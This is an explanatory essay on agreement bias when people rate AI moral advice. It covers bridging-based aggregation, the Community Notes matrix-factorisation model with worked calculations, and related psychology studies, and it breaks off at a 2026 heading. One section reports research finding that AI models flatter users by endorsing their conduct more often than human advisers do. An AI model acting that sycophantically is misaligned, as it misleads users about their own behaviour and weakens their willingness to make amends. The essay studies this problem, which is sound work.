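# Cross-prior approval and bridging-based aggregation as remedies for agreement bias in rating AI moral advice

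## What is agreement bias, and what would it mean to cancel it?

AI companies and researchers often judge a model's answers by asking people whether they approve of them. They can judge moral advice the same way, by having a group of raters score the model's reply to a user's dilemma. But many raters already have a view of the dilemma, and people tend to like advice that matches their view. Agreement bias is the part of a rater's approval that comes from this match rather than from the quality of the advice.

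One possible remedy, bridging-based aggregation, comes from social media. The term covers rules that score an item by its approval among people who usually disagree with each other, or who disagree on the question at hand. The best-known example is the rule that selects Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), which are short pieces of context that users write for posts they consider misleading.

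### One dilemma and 100 raters

Suppose someone writes to an AI system: "A close friend has claimed unemployment benefit for a year while working for cash. Should I report her?" A developer recruits 100 raters to judge possible replies. Before reading any replies, 70 raters think the user should report the friend and 30 think the user should not. A rater's answer at this point is their prior verdict. Raters with the same prior verdict on a question form a camp, so this question has camps of 70 and 30. Camps are defined separately for each question, so two raters who disagree about reporting the friend may be in the same camp on whether to lie to a dying relative.

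An example with four replies and invented figures shows the mechanism. Each verdict has one well-argued reply and one badly argued reply. On quality alone, 30% of any group would approve of a well-argued reply and 10% would approve of a badly argued one. If a reply matches the group's prior verdict, its approval rises by 60 percentage points.

| Reply | Approval in the "report" camp (70 raters) | Approval in the "don't report" camp (30 raters) | Approvals out of 100 |
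|---|---|---|---|
| "Report", well argued | 90% | 30% | 72 |
| "Report", badly argued | 70% | 10% | 52 |
| "Don't report", well argued | 30% | 90% | 48 |
| "Don't report", badly argued | 10% | 70% | 28 |

Both "report" replies win a majority, and neither "don't report" reply does. Total approval still ranks the better argument first when two replies reach the same verdict. It goes wrong when the verdicts differ, because a bad argument for the popular verdict beats a good argument for the unpopular one by 52 to 48.

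Let *p* be the larger camp's share of the raters, *b* the bonus from a match, and *q* the extra approval that a good argument earns. The badly argued reply gains *pb* from matches, while the well-argued one gains (1 − *p*)*b* from matches plus *q* for quality. The badly argued reply therefore wins whenever (2*p* − 1)*b* is greater than *q*. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 60 = 24 points and *q* is 20, so the badly argued reply wins. With a 60–40 split, the left side falls to 12 points and the well-argued reply wins.

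The result therefore depends on whom the developer happened to recruit. A pool with 70 raters against reporting would reverse the result for the same four texts. A developer who trained a model to maximise total approval would partly be teaching it the majority verdict of the rating pool.

### Why ask raters at all?

A developer can check a model's arithmetic against an answer key, but there is no key that both camps would accept for advice about the friend's fraud. Approval has to serve as a proxy for what people would endorse after thinking the matter through, which is harder to observe.

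The gap between the two is a familiar problem in politics. van Gelder (2012) described it in *Cultivating Deliberation for Democracy*, which presented YourView, an Australian website where citizens voted and commented on public issues such as a carbon tax. He called a simple tally of the site's votes the raw vote. He did not think it could represent the public's wisdom, because participants had selected themselves and might be voting without much thought. He made a similar complaint about opinion polls, whose respondents typically know little about the issue, have hardly reflected on it and have absorbed a good deal of paid persuasion. As evidence he pointed to deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of citizens questions experts and debates face to face. Opinion typically shifts substantially in these exercises, which suggests that first opinions are a poor guide to considered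 ones.

Agreement bias lets raters' first opinions influence their ratings. The badly argued "report" reply gets 52 approvals, 42 of them only because its verdict matches the rater's own. Those 42 raters had made up their minds before they read the advice, so we learn very little about it from their approval.

One objection is that if the user really ought to report the friend, a reply that says so is better advice for that reason, and the raters who favour it are responding to quality. The definition partly answers this. A rater who marks down an opposed reply because it misstates the penalty for fraud is not showing agreement bias, unless they would forgive the same error in a reply they agreed with. But the definition cannot settle which verdict is correct, so it leaves the verdict's correctness out of "quality" and includes only things that both camps could in principle recognise, such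 as accurate facts, sound reasoning and attention to what the user stands to lose. Anyone who thinks that 70 people are more likely to be right than 30 will see some information in the majority's verdict, and a rule that removes agreement bias discards that information too.

Designers of rating systems have met the same problem with factual material. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked on the system that became Community Notes, observed in *Birdwatch* that a rating depends on the rater's prior beliefs as well as on the note's properties. Large groups of users might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits their beliefs, and a well-sourced note might fail because its wording sounds partisan. The team had no direct information about raters' beliefs, so they had to infer viewpoints from past ratings. The task is easier in principle for researchers studying moral advice,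 because they can ask raters for their verdicts before showing them the replies.

### Counting approval from both camps

One proposal is to look for cross-prior approval, which is approval of the same answer by raters from opposed camps. This helps because when someone in the "don't report" camp approves a reply that recommends reporting, agreement with the recommendation cannot explain the approval, so something else about the reply must explain it.

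Cancelling agreement bias means combining the ratings so that the match no longer affects the order of the replies. The simplest way is to calculate approval within each camp and average the two figures, which gives the 30 raters as much weight as the 70. In the example, both well-argued replies then score 60 and both badly argued ones score 40. Each reply gets the 60-point bonus from exactly one camp, which adds 30 points to every average, so only quality affects the order. This works because the example assumes a match is worth the same in both camps, which may not be true of real raters. The average can pick out good advice on either side, but it doesn't settle which side is right, because the best case for reporting and the best case against it score the same.

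Systems rewarded approval across a divide before the approach had a general name. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, trace the first implementation to YourView in 2012. The site weighted each vote by the participant's credibility score. Club Troppo's *The middleware of democracy. Or from knowledge to wisdom* (2014) explains, in what it says is a simplified description, that credibility went to people whose comments earned the highest ratings from those who disagreed with them. Van Gelder (2016) writes that the project had its "moment of glory" in Fairfax Media's coverage of the 2013 Australian election and saw no real activity after 2014. Polis, an online consultation tool best known for its use in Taiwan, came to the idea independently. It groups participants by how they vote and promotes statements that find agreement across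 the groups. Twitter began the pilot of Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, in January 2021. Twitter's launch announcement, *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation*, named domination by "a simple majority" as a problem to solve. But Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that the first version did not use bridging, and a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". The team used data from the pilot to develop a replacement, which looks for notes that people with opposed rating histories both find helpful. In May 2022, Ovadya (2022) named the general approach in *Bridging-Based Ranking* and cited both Birdwatch and Polis as early cases.

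Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube mostly rank the posts in their feeds by how much engagement they expect. Ovadya argued that this rewards politicians, journalists and everyone else for being divisive, because division holds attention. Bridging-based ranking would instead reward content that produces "positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". In his example, members of a green party and a blue party react to four posts, which are then ranked for a green user's feed. The top post is the only one that members of both parties actively like, although no green member wrote it. The most divisive post comes last. Ovadya noted that pushing the other side's opinions at people can increase polarisation, and bridging-based ranking does not aim to do this. The method can work from patterns of reaction alone, without interpreting the posts.

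He also addressed the complaint that bridging could be bad for democracy, and accepted that a heavy-handed version might stifle necessary activism. In his conclusion, he wrote that platforms may also need to promote information the public critically needs over content that is "bridge-building but frivolous". This point bears more directly on advice, which can also please both sides because it contains so little to dislike.

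### The worry about saying little

In moral advice, a noncommittal reply closely resembles the frivolous post. Replies to the user with the fraudulent friend can differ in how noncommittal they are, as well as in their verdict.

A committed answer recommends one option: "Report her, because that money is meant for people who have no other income, and a year is too long to be a mistake."

A balanced answer gives the case for each side and recommends neither: "Reporting her protects a fund that others rely on, but she could lose the flat and you could lose the friendship, so the decision depends a lot on whether she could get by without the money."

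An evasive answer, such as "This is a very personal situation, and only you can know what feels right," gives the user no help in deciding.

A committed answer need not be one-sided, because it can state the other side's case fairly and still reject it. Distinguishing balanced answers from evasive ones is just as important. Neither makes a recommendation, so a rule that penalized every reply without one would penalize useful answers along with empty ones. The balanced reply above at least tells the user what to find out next.

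A reply without a recommendation neither matches nor contradicts anyone's prior verdict, so agreement bias neither raises nor lowers its approval. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 35% of each camp approves of such an evasive reply. Under a rule that averages the two camps, it scores 35, while the well-argued committed replies score 60. If a rule instead scores each reply by the camp that likes it least, the evasive reply still scores 35, but the well-argued committed replies drop to 30. Both rules cancel the bias among the four committed replies, but only the second ranks the evasive reply above all of them. Whether it would do so with real ratings depends on how much people dislike evasion, which would have to be tested by experiment.

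Community Notes can choose to show nothing, but an AI adviser has to send some reply. Baxter and colleagues explain that no note appears when raters who have disagreed in the past cannot agree on any proposed note. They defend this on the ground that a note only one side accepts would do little to inform the other. They also report that notes often succeed on the most polarising subjects by sticking to quite objective points, for instance that a video of a bombing is two years old and comes from a different conflict. But in the case of the fraudulent friend, both camps may accept every fact about the benefit claim and still disagree about what the person asking should do.

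## How much does a rater's own verdict affect approval of moral advice?

The 60-point bonus for a matching verdict in the example above was invented. Psychologists have shown for decades that people rate an argument higher when they like its conclusion, and newer experiments suggest that they do the same with advice from AI systems. However, those results are hard to turn into a measurement of agreement bias, and one experiment from 2026 seems to contradict them.

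### Judging arguments by their conclusions

In a classic 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, and gave each student two fictitious studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half of the students, the first method showed deterrence and the second did not, while for the rest the results were reversed. Students on each side thought the study supporting their view was better conducted and more convincing. The methods could not explain this, because students rated the same method more highly when its result supported their view. The researchers called the effect biased assimilation. Psychologists also use a broader term, myside bias, for people's tendency to judge evidence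 and arguments more favourably when these support their existing beliefs.

Deans-Browne and Singmann looked for the effect in the kind of argument people post on social media. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), they measured participants' beliefs about eight claims, then had them rate good and bad arguments. The raters' beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. In a follow-up, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, participants again preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs, but they also rated good arguments above both inconsistent arguments and appeals to authority. The entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, lists this follow-up as the only replication so far, and it comes from the original team.

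*Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023) reports one analysis in which people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. A different statistical model of the data did not support this result, and Deans-Browne and Singmann concluded that the best way to measure belief bias was still an open question. This matters here because the earlier example added a fixed bonus for agreement to a fixed reward for quality, which would be too simple if conviction changes how closely people read.

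People can also mistake the effect of readers' beliefs for an effect of the writing. Researchers who study online debates had credited debaters' language with changing readers' minds. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) used data from a debate forum to separate the effect of the language from that of readers' prior beliefs. A developer who compares two pieces of moral advice has the same difficulty separating these effects.

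### Advice that takes the user's side

The largest experiments on agreement in AI advice concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Two of them used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read one AI reply.

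According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the agreeing reply was GPT-4o's original answer. For the disagreeing reply, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite that answer in the same style, but with the forum's verdict and a human commenter's arguments. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

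The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeing reply compared with the disagreeing one. Participants rated quality and willingness to return from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Would use again | Trust in its competence | Trust in its integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
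| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but none reaches a full point. Falsely telling participants in the second experiment that a person had written an AI system's reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, so taking the user's side had a somewhat larger effect than apparent human authorship.

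Better advice is unlikely to explain why raters preferred the agreeing replies. Those replies contradicted the forum's verdict and were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective. Participants who read them also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, and they suspect that training on users' ratings is partly responsible.

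Still, the figures in the table do not measure agreement bias as defined here, because the researchers did not ask participants for their verdict before the advice. They varied whether the reply endorsed the participant's conduct, which can differ from agreeing with the participant's verdict. In their own example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user but contradicts the user's verdict.

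The participants also had more at stake than an ordinary rater does. A person paid to judge advice about someone else's friend can read "you should not report her" without feeling accused, so agreement may matter less to raters than it did to these participants. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so the gap could arise because people like approval, dislike criticism, or both. The team had found that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval.

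### Advisors that recommend the other option

The main evidence on the other side comes from Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They recruited 121 people in the US and the UK, who first completed a 21-item values questionnaire by rating how much they resembled each person it described. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, the writer's best friend Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the writer has an important presentation to prepare for Monday. The writer must choose between going to the party, which fits with care for people close to them, and staying at home, which fits with personal achievement.

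The researchers had four replies for each dilemma, because either option can be defended from either value. They used the questionnaire to find which value each participant ranked higher, then showed that participant three of the four replies. The table shows how this worked for someone who ranks care above achievement. Participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, and the percentages are shares of those choices, averaged over all eight dilemmas.

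| Advisor matches the participant's values in | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reasons | Go to the party | Maya has always been there for you | 31% |
| Recommendation only | Go to the party | It shows you can handle pressure, which builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | You are too worn out to be warm company, and the friendship needs care that lasts | 40% |

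The advisor that shared the participant's values but recommended the opposite option came first. It led the advisor that matched both values and recommendation by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7) and the one that matched only the recommendation by 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2). The gap between the other two was too small to distinguish from chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to the option they lean towards if it appeals to things they care about.

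The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisors tasks. They chose which advisor, if any, to consult on new tasks such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, which to let draft a message to a friend, and which to let act for them. Compared with the first part, the balance between the two advisors with matching reasons moved 12.9 points towards the one that also matched on the recommendation, leaving no advisor with a reliable lead. Participants also became more reluctant to use any advisor, rejecting all three in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about letting an advisor act. Greater autonomy may not fully explain the change, since the tasks were new and participants chose without seeing what any advisor would say about them.

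The 40% may still be compatible with agreement bias, because two of the three advisors recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and may have split the vote. Together they received 60% of the choices. If participants had ignored the reasons and picked a reply with the recommendation they preferred, and this was the option their values pointed to in 60% of cases, those two advisors would have received about 30% each and the third 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. There is some evidence that the reasons were easy to overlook. When the researchers tested the replies on a separate group of readers, these readers usually identified the value behind a single reply, but rated pairs with the same recommendation only 3.02 out of 5 for how different their reasons were.

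The researchers also never recorded the participants' verdicts. They inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that the participant might decide differently. Someone who ranks care above achievement might still think that a presentation matters more than a party. If every participant chose an advisor who agreed with their actual verdict, and the questionnaire predicted that verdict 60% of the time, 40% of choices would again go to the supposedly opposing advisor. The shares alone are therefore not enough to distinguish total agreement bias from a real taste for disagreement.

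Participants also chose an advisor rather than scoring the answers, and a person can want to hear from someone who disagrees but still rate the advice poorly. Even so, the result is at odds with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people would rather return to the model that had sided with them. If both findings hold, the kind of disagreement may explain the difference. The disagreeing replies about Reddit disputes told participants that they had behaved badly, while the opposing advisor in this study only suggested a different choice in a decision they had not yet made.

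### When agreement is a good reason to approve

Even a clean measurement of how much a matching verdict raises approval would not show that raters are making a mistake, since the verdict may be correct. Lord, Ross and Lepper similarly thought it reasonable for the students in their study to interpret new evidence in light of what they already knew, but faulted them for then using that evidence to become more certain of their original view.

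A calculation with invented figures shows how large the reasonable part of a rater's preference for agreement can be. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that the user should report the friend. She thinks the adviser is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful adviser reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and a careless one half the time. A careful adviser would then say "report" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a careless one with probability 0.5. If the reply is "report", the chance that the adviser is careful rises to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.5), or 58%. If the reply is "don't report", it falls to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.5), or 39%. The rater therefore has good reason to think better of an adviser that says "report", even before she considers its arguments.

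An equally confident rater in the other camp can reason the same way and reach the opposite result, and at least one of them starts from a mistaken verdict. So a developer cannot treat the extra approval as evidence of good advice without first deciding which camp is right. The inference should also matter less when the advice includes its reasons, because a rater can then check them instead of guessing their quality from the verdict.

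Good reasoning can also produce agreement. In *Critical or Compliant?*, an earlier experiment with the same first author, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral scenario with a picture. The researchers damaged some of the explanations by removing a step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. People who agreed more with the model's verdict also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error in the reasoning (−0.29).

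That looks like agreement bias, but participants rated their agreement after reading the explanation and saying whether it contained an error. When the reasoning was flawed, those who spotted a flaw rated their agreement at 3.30 out of 7 on average, and those who missed it at 4.08. Noticing the flaw may have made some of them agree less with the verdict, so the researchers do not claim that agreement made people less attentive.

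### Separating the match from the quality

A fair test needs raters who have already given their own verdict, and replies that argue for each recommendation both well and badly, like the four about the fraudulent friend. The effect of agreement is then the average approval of the two replies that match the rater's verdict minus the average for the two that oppose it. The effect of quality is the average for the two well-argued replies minus the average for the two badly argued ones.

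The four figures can also show whether people read more leniently when they agree. The table's first row repeats the figures for the fraudulent friend, and the second gives a new invented case in which the match is still worth 60 points and quality 20.

| | Matching, well argued | Matching, badly argued | Opposed, well argued | Opposed, badly argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scrutiny | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
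| Lenient towards own side | 90% | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Raters who apply equal scrutiny take 20 points off a reply for bad arguments, whichever side it takes. The lenient raters take off only 10 points when they like the recommendation and 30 when they don't. This pattern is better evidence of bias than a gap in overall approval, because being right about the verdict doesn't justify overlooking a bad argument for it. A researcher would have to rule out a ceiling effect, though, since a reply that nearly everyone approves of has little room to gain from better arguments.

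Raters need to give their own verdicts before they read the advice, because the advice can change them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed 1,269 people's judgments on whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, with or without supporting arguments, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Across these versions, 70% to 78% thought it was right to push when the advice was in favour, compared with 18% to 27% when it was against. Removing the arguments made no significant difference.

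If a researcher asked those people for their verdicts only after they had read the advice, most would give the verdict the advice had led them to, and nearly every reply would seem popular with people who already agreed with it. But asking beforehand may make people cling to the verdict they state. To check for this, a researcher could ask only a random half of the raters beforehand and see whether the two halves score the same replies differently.

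The badly argued replies also need flaws that readers can notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about half of the cautiously worded explanations and 41% of the confidently worded ones, although tone had little effect on how much they agreed. If the "report" replies were worded more confidently than the "don't report" replies, a researcher could mistake the effect of tone for leniency.

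Raters may also need to answer more than one question. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 230 people whether they agreed with a moral judgment and, separately, whether they agreed with its justification. The researchers averaged the two answers, so someone who agreed with only the judgment got the same score, 0.5, as someone who agreed with only the justification. Keeping the answers separate would help measure agreement bias and may help correct for it.

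Finally, both camps have to rate the same replies. Suppose that everyone gives the "report" replies *d* extra points, perhaps because they are better written. Let *b*₁ be the bonus that the "report" camp gives to replies that match its verdict, and *b*₂ the same bonus in the other camp. The first camp will favour its own side by *b*₁ + *d* and the second by *b*₂ − *d*. The average of the two gaps is (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/2, which doesn't depend on *d*, so it estimates the typical bonus. But if the first gap is larger than the second, the researcher can't tell whether the "report" camp is more biased or the "report" replies are better, possibly because reporting is the right thing to do.

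Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments share much of this design. They measured beliefs first and varied the quality of the arguments, but the arguments were not advice to someone facing a decision. For moral advice, Park and colleagues have published all 32 replies to their eight dilemmas, with each option defended from two different values. A researcher could add a badly argued version of each reply, ask participants what they would do before showing them the replies, and have them score every one.

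## How does the Community Notes algorithm find notes that opponents both rate helpful?

The test described above needs raters who state their verdicts first and then score every reply. Birdwatch had neither, because contributors never told Twitter where they stood and rated only the notes they chose to rate. Wojcik and colleagues report that 7,544 people gave about 160,000 ratings in the first 45 weeks, when the pool held 15,368 notes. A table with a row for each rater and a column for each note would have had 116 million cells, with a rating in only about one in 720. The median note had four ratings.

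Raters didn't choose their notes at random either. Wojcik and colleagues cite earlier research in which Birdwatch contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side, so a note's share of "helpful" ratings depended partly on who rated it.

The team dealt with this by using matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict, for example, how much a subscriber would like a film they haven't seen. It gives each person and each item a few numbers, then adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. A film service would use the results to show each subscriber something different, but the Birdwatch team wanted a single score for each note. They used the technique to estimate how much of a note's approval came from its raters' viewpoints, and scored the note on what was left.

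### The four terms of the model

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. Contributors can also choose "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5, according to the explainer *Community Notes by X*. For each rater *u* and note *n*, the model makes this prediction:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Global intercept | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
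| *i*ᵤ | Rater intercept | How lenient this rater is |
| *i*ₙ | Note intercept | How helpful raters find this note, beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain |
| *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ | Rater factor times note factor | How well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's |

The factors can be positive or negative. The predicted rating rises when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign, because their product is positive, and falls when the signs differ. A note with a factor near zero gets much the same response from everyone, apart from differences in leniency.

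Suppose μ is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5. A slightly lenient rater (intercept 0.1) with a factor of 0.8 has a predicted rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.0. An equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.8 has a predicted rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. The whole difference comes from the viewpoint term, and the note's intercept is 0.3 for both raters.

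The model infers the factors from patterns in the ratings, without anyone labeling them as left or right. Two people who keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes will therefore tend to get factors with opposite signs. The signs are arbitrary, since reversing all of them would leave every prediction unchanged.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the raters on either side of zero "camps". These differ somewhat from the camps in the fraudulent-friend example, because a person's factor summarises their whole rating history and stays the same across notes, whereas a prior verdict belongs to one question.

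A single factor reduces each person's views to one number, which is crude. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second factor, but the typical error on ratings not used to fit the model fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one factor, partly because the small dataset made overfitting likely, and expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. X still uses a single factor, according to *Two Fault Lines*.

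### Penalties, thresholds and filters

To fit the model, a computer starts with rough values and changes them in small steps, looking for the values that make the following quantity as small as possible when added up over all the ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two penalise large values, a technique called regularisation. Without these penalties, the model could easily fit a note with only five ratings almost perfectly by chance.

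The algorithm penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it favors viewpoint over general helpfulness as the explanation for a high rating. A note's intercept therefore rises mainly when viewpoint cannot account for its approval. Wojcik and colleagues chose this difference because they thought that showing a poor note to the public would do more damage than missing a good one.

The note intercept then decides the label. A note at 0.40 or above is "currently rated helpful" and appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below is "currently rated not helpful", and anything in between "needs more ratings". The intercept is the part of the predicted rating that the other terms don't account for, shrunk by the penalties, so 0.40 does not mean that 40% of raters approved. Most notes in the pilot were highly polarised, but those with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have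 factors close to zero, as we would expect if both sides liked the high ones and disliked the low ones.

The algorithm also filters the raters. It first leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have given fewer than ten, which reduced the pilot data to 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. It then fits the model, gives each note a provisional label and checks how often each rater agreed with those labels. This check counts only the first five ratings on a note, and only if they came within 48 hours, when raters could not yet have copied the label or looked up other people's ratings. The algorithm then removes anyone who matched the labels less than 66% of the time.

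Raters who also write notes must have written at least five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one, and their notes must have an average intercept of at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The algorithm then fitted the model again and gave final labels to 5,787 notes.

The agreement filter is meant to exclude very poor raters, but it can't distinguish careless raters from careful ones with unusual standards, since both often disagree with the label. That may be acceptable when raters are judging whether a note helps people understand a post. It would be harder to justify for moral advice, where someone who regularly rejects answers that both camps like may have noticed something both missed.

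Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all the remaining raters equal influence, whether they are good or bad judges.

### What the formula does with two camps

Two short calculations show why a large camp can't simply outvote a small one. Both follow from the published formula, but Wojcik and colleagues don't report them. They simplify the real system by treating the raters' factors as already known.

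Suppose that every rater in one camp has a factor of +1 and every rater in the other has a factor of −1. Everyone's leniency is zero, μ is fixed, and there are no penalties. Let *A* be the first camp's average rating of a note and *B* the second camp's. The model predicts μ + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ for everyone in the first camp and μ + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ for everyone in the second. The error is smallest when each prediction equals the camp's average, and the model has two numbers to adjust, so it can match both averages exactly:

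μ + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = *A*
μ + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = *B*

Adding the two equations gives *i*ₙ = (*A* + *B*)/2 − μ, so the intercept is the unweighted mean of the two camps' approval minus the global mean. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *f*ₙ = (*A* − *B*)/2, so the factor captures the disagreement between the camps. Neither formula includes the number of raters in each camp, so a camp of three counts as much as a camp of 3,000, although its average will be far less reliable.

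This is the same rule as averaging the two camps in the fraudulent-friend example. Researchers who have asked raters for their prior verdicts could use this version directly, coding each verdict as +1 or −1.

Now suppose that only the first camp has rated the note, and that its approval exceeds μ by *c*. The model has to divide *c* between the note's intercept and its factor, but any division with *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = *c* fits the ratings equally well. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the note is excellent or just suits the people who rated it.

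The penalties settle the matter. Attributing all of *c* to the intercept costs 0.15*c*², and attributing all of it to the factor costs 0.03*c*². The cheapest division is a mixture in which moving a little more from one to the other would no longer reduce the total. That happens when 0.15*i*ₙ = 0.03*f*ₙ, so the factor is five times the intercept. The intercept is then *c*/6 and the factor 5*c*/6. (If the model can also leave part of *c* unexplained, as the real one can, the intercept is slightly smaller, at *c*/6.15.)

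A rating cannot exceed 1, so if μ is zero or more, *c* cannot exceed 1 and the intercept cannot exceed about 0.17. In this simplified case, a note that only one camp has rated cannot reach 0.40, however many of that camp approve of it. Approval from the other camp raises the intercept, because a large positive factor would then predict low ratings from people who gave high ones.

The result depends on how far the raters are from the middle. If they all have a factor of *s* instead of 1, the same calculation gives an intercept of *c*/(1 + 5*s*²). The intercept is 44% of the excess at *s* = 0.5 and 100% at *s* = 0. By this formula, approval from raters near the middle can also produce a high intercept, although Wojcik and colleagues write that a high intercept requires approval from raters with a diversity of factors. The note intercept is therefore a looser standard than cross-prior approval.

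The penalties also let camp size affect the results slightly. The table reuses the four replies about the fraudulent friend, with 70 raters in the "report" camp, 30 in the other, and μ set at 0.50, the average approval across all four replies.

| Reply | Approvals out of 100 | Note intercept without penalties | Note intercept with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report", well argued | 72 | 0.10 | 0.088 |
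| "Report", badly argued | 52 | −0.10 | −0.081 |
| "Don't report", well argued | 48 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| "Don't report", badly argued | 28 | −0.10 | −0.088 |

With penalties, the model can no longer fit both camps' ratings exactly, and it fits the camp with more ratings more closely. The majority's well-argued reply therefore scores slightly higher than the minority's, but both still score higher than the badly argued replies. With these figures, the majority would have to outnumber the minority by about 68 to 1 before its badly argued reply scored higher than the minority's well-argued one.

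### Did the selected notes appeal to both sides?

The calculations depend on the factors capturing opposed viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues checked this by surveying Twitter users who had not taken part in Birdwatch and who reported their own party. If the factors had captured something irrelevant, such as a preference for short notes, there would have been no particular reason to expect the algorithm to select notes that appealed to both Democrats and Republicans.

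After a small pilot, the researchers surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. Each respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet, and some, chosen at random, also saw a note. The researchers asked some respondents whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim, and a separate group whether the note was helpful for understanding the issue.

The December survey used 38 notes to compare several ways of choosing notes. People who saw notes chosen by Birdwatch's original rule, the 84% threshold, were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with it.

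Readers also found the new algorithm's notes more helpful than the baseline methods' notes, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 points among Republicans. We would expect this pattern if most active raters leaned Democratic, because a supermajority rule would then have favoured notes that suited Democratic readers. This is also the most direct evidence here that a bridging rule can help the side that a simple vote count serves less well.

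The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team used the December survey to choose its algorithm, and the best performer among several candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck. The April survey tested only notes that the chosen algorithm had scored highly, so it could not repeat the comparison with the 84% rule. Notes reduced agreement with the tweet by 26% in April, well below December's 41%. Luck in December could explain the drop, but so could the April survey's inclusion of notes that scored below the threshold for publication.

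In April, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But the notes reduced agreement with the tweets by a similar amount in both parties, with no statistically significant difference, so readers could apparently learn from a note without liking it.

Twitter then tested the notes in normal use by randomly showing them to some users and hiding them from others. Users who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The team thought this probably understated the effect, because delays in their data made it hard to identify exactly who had seen a note. But the test compared notes with no notes, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the bridging rule. Notes chosen by the old rule might have reduced sharing too.

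### The system in 2026

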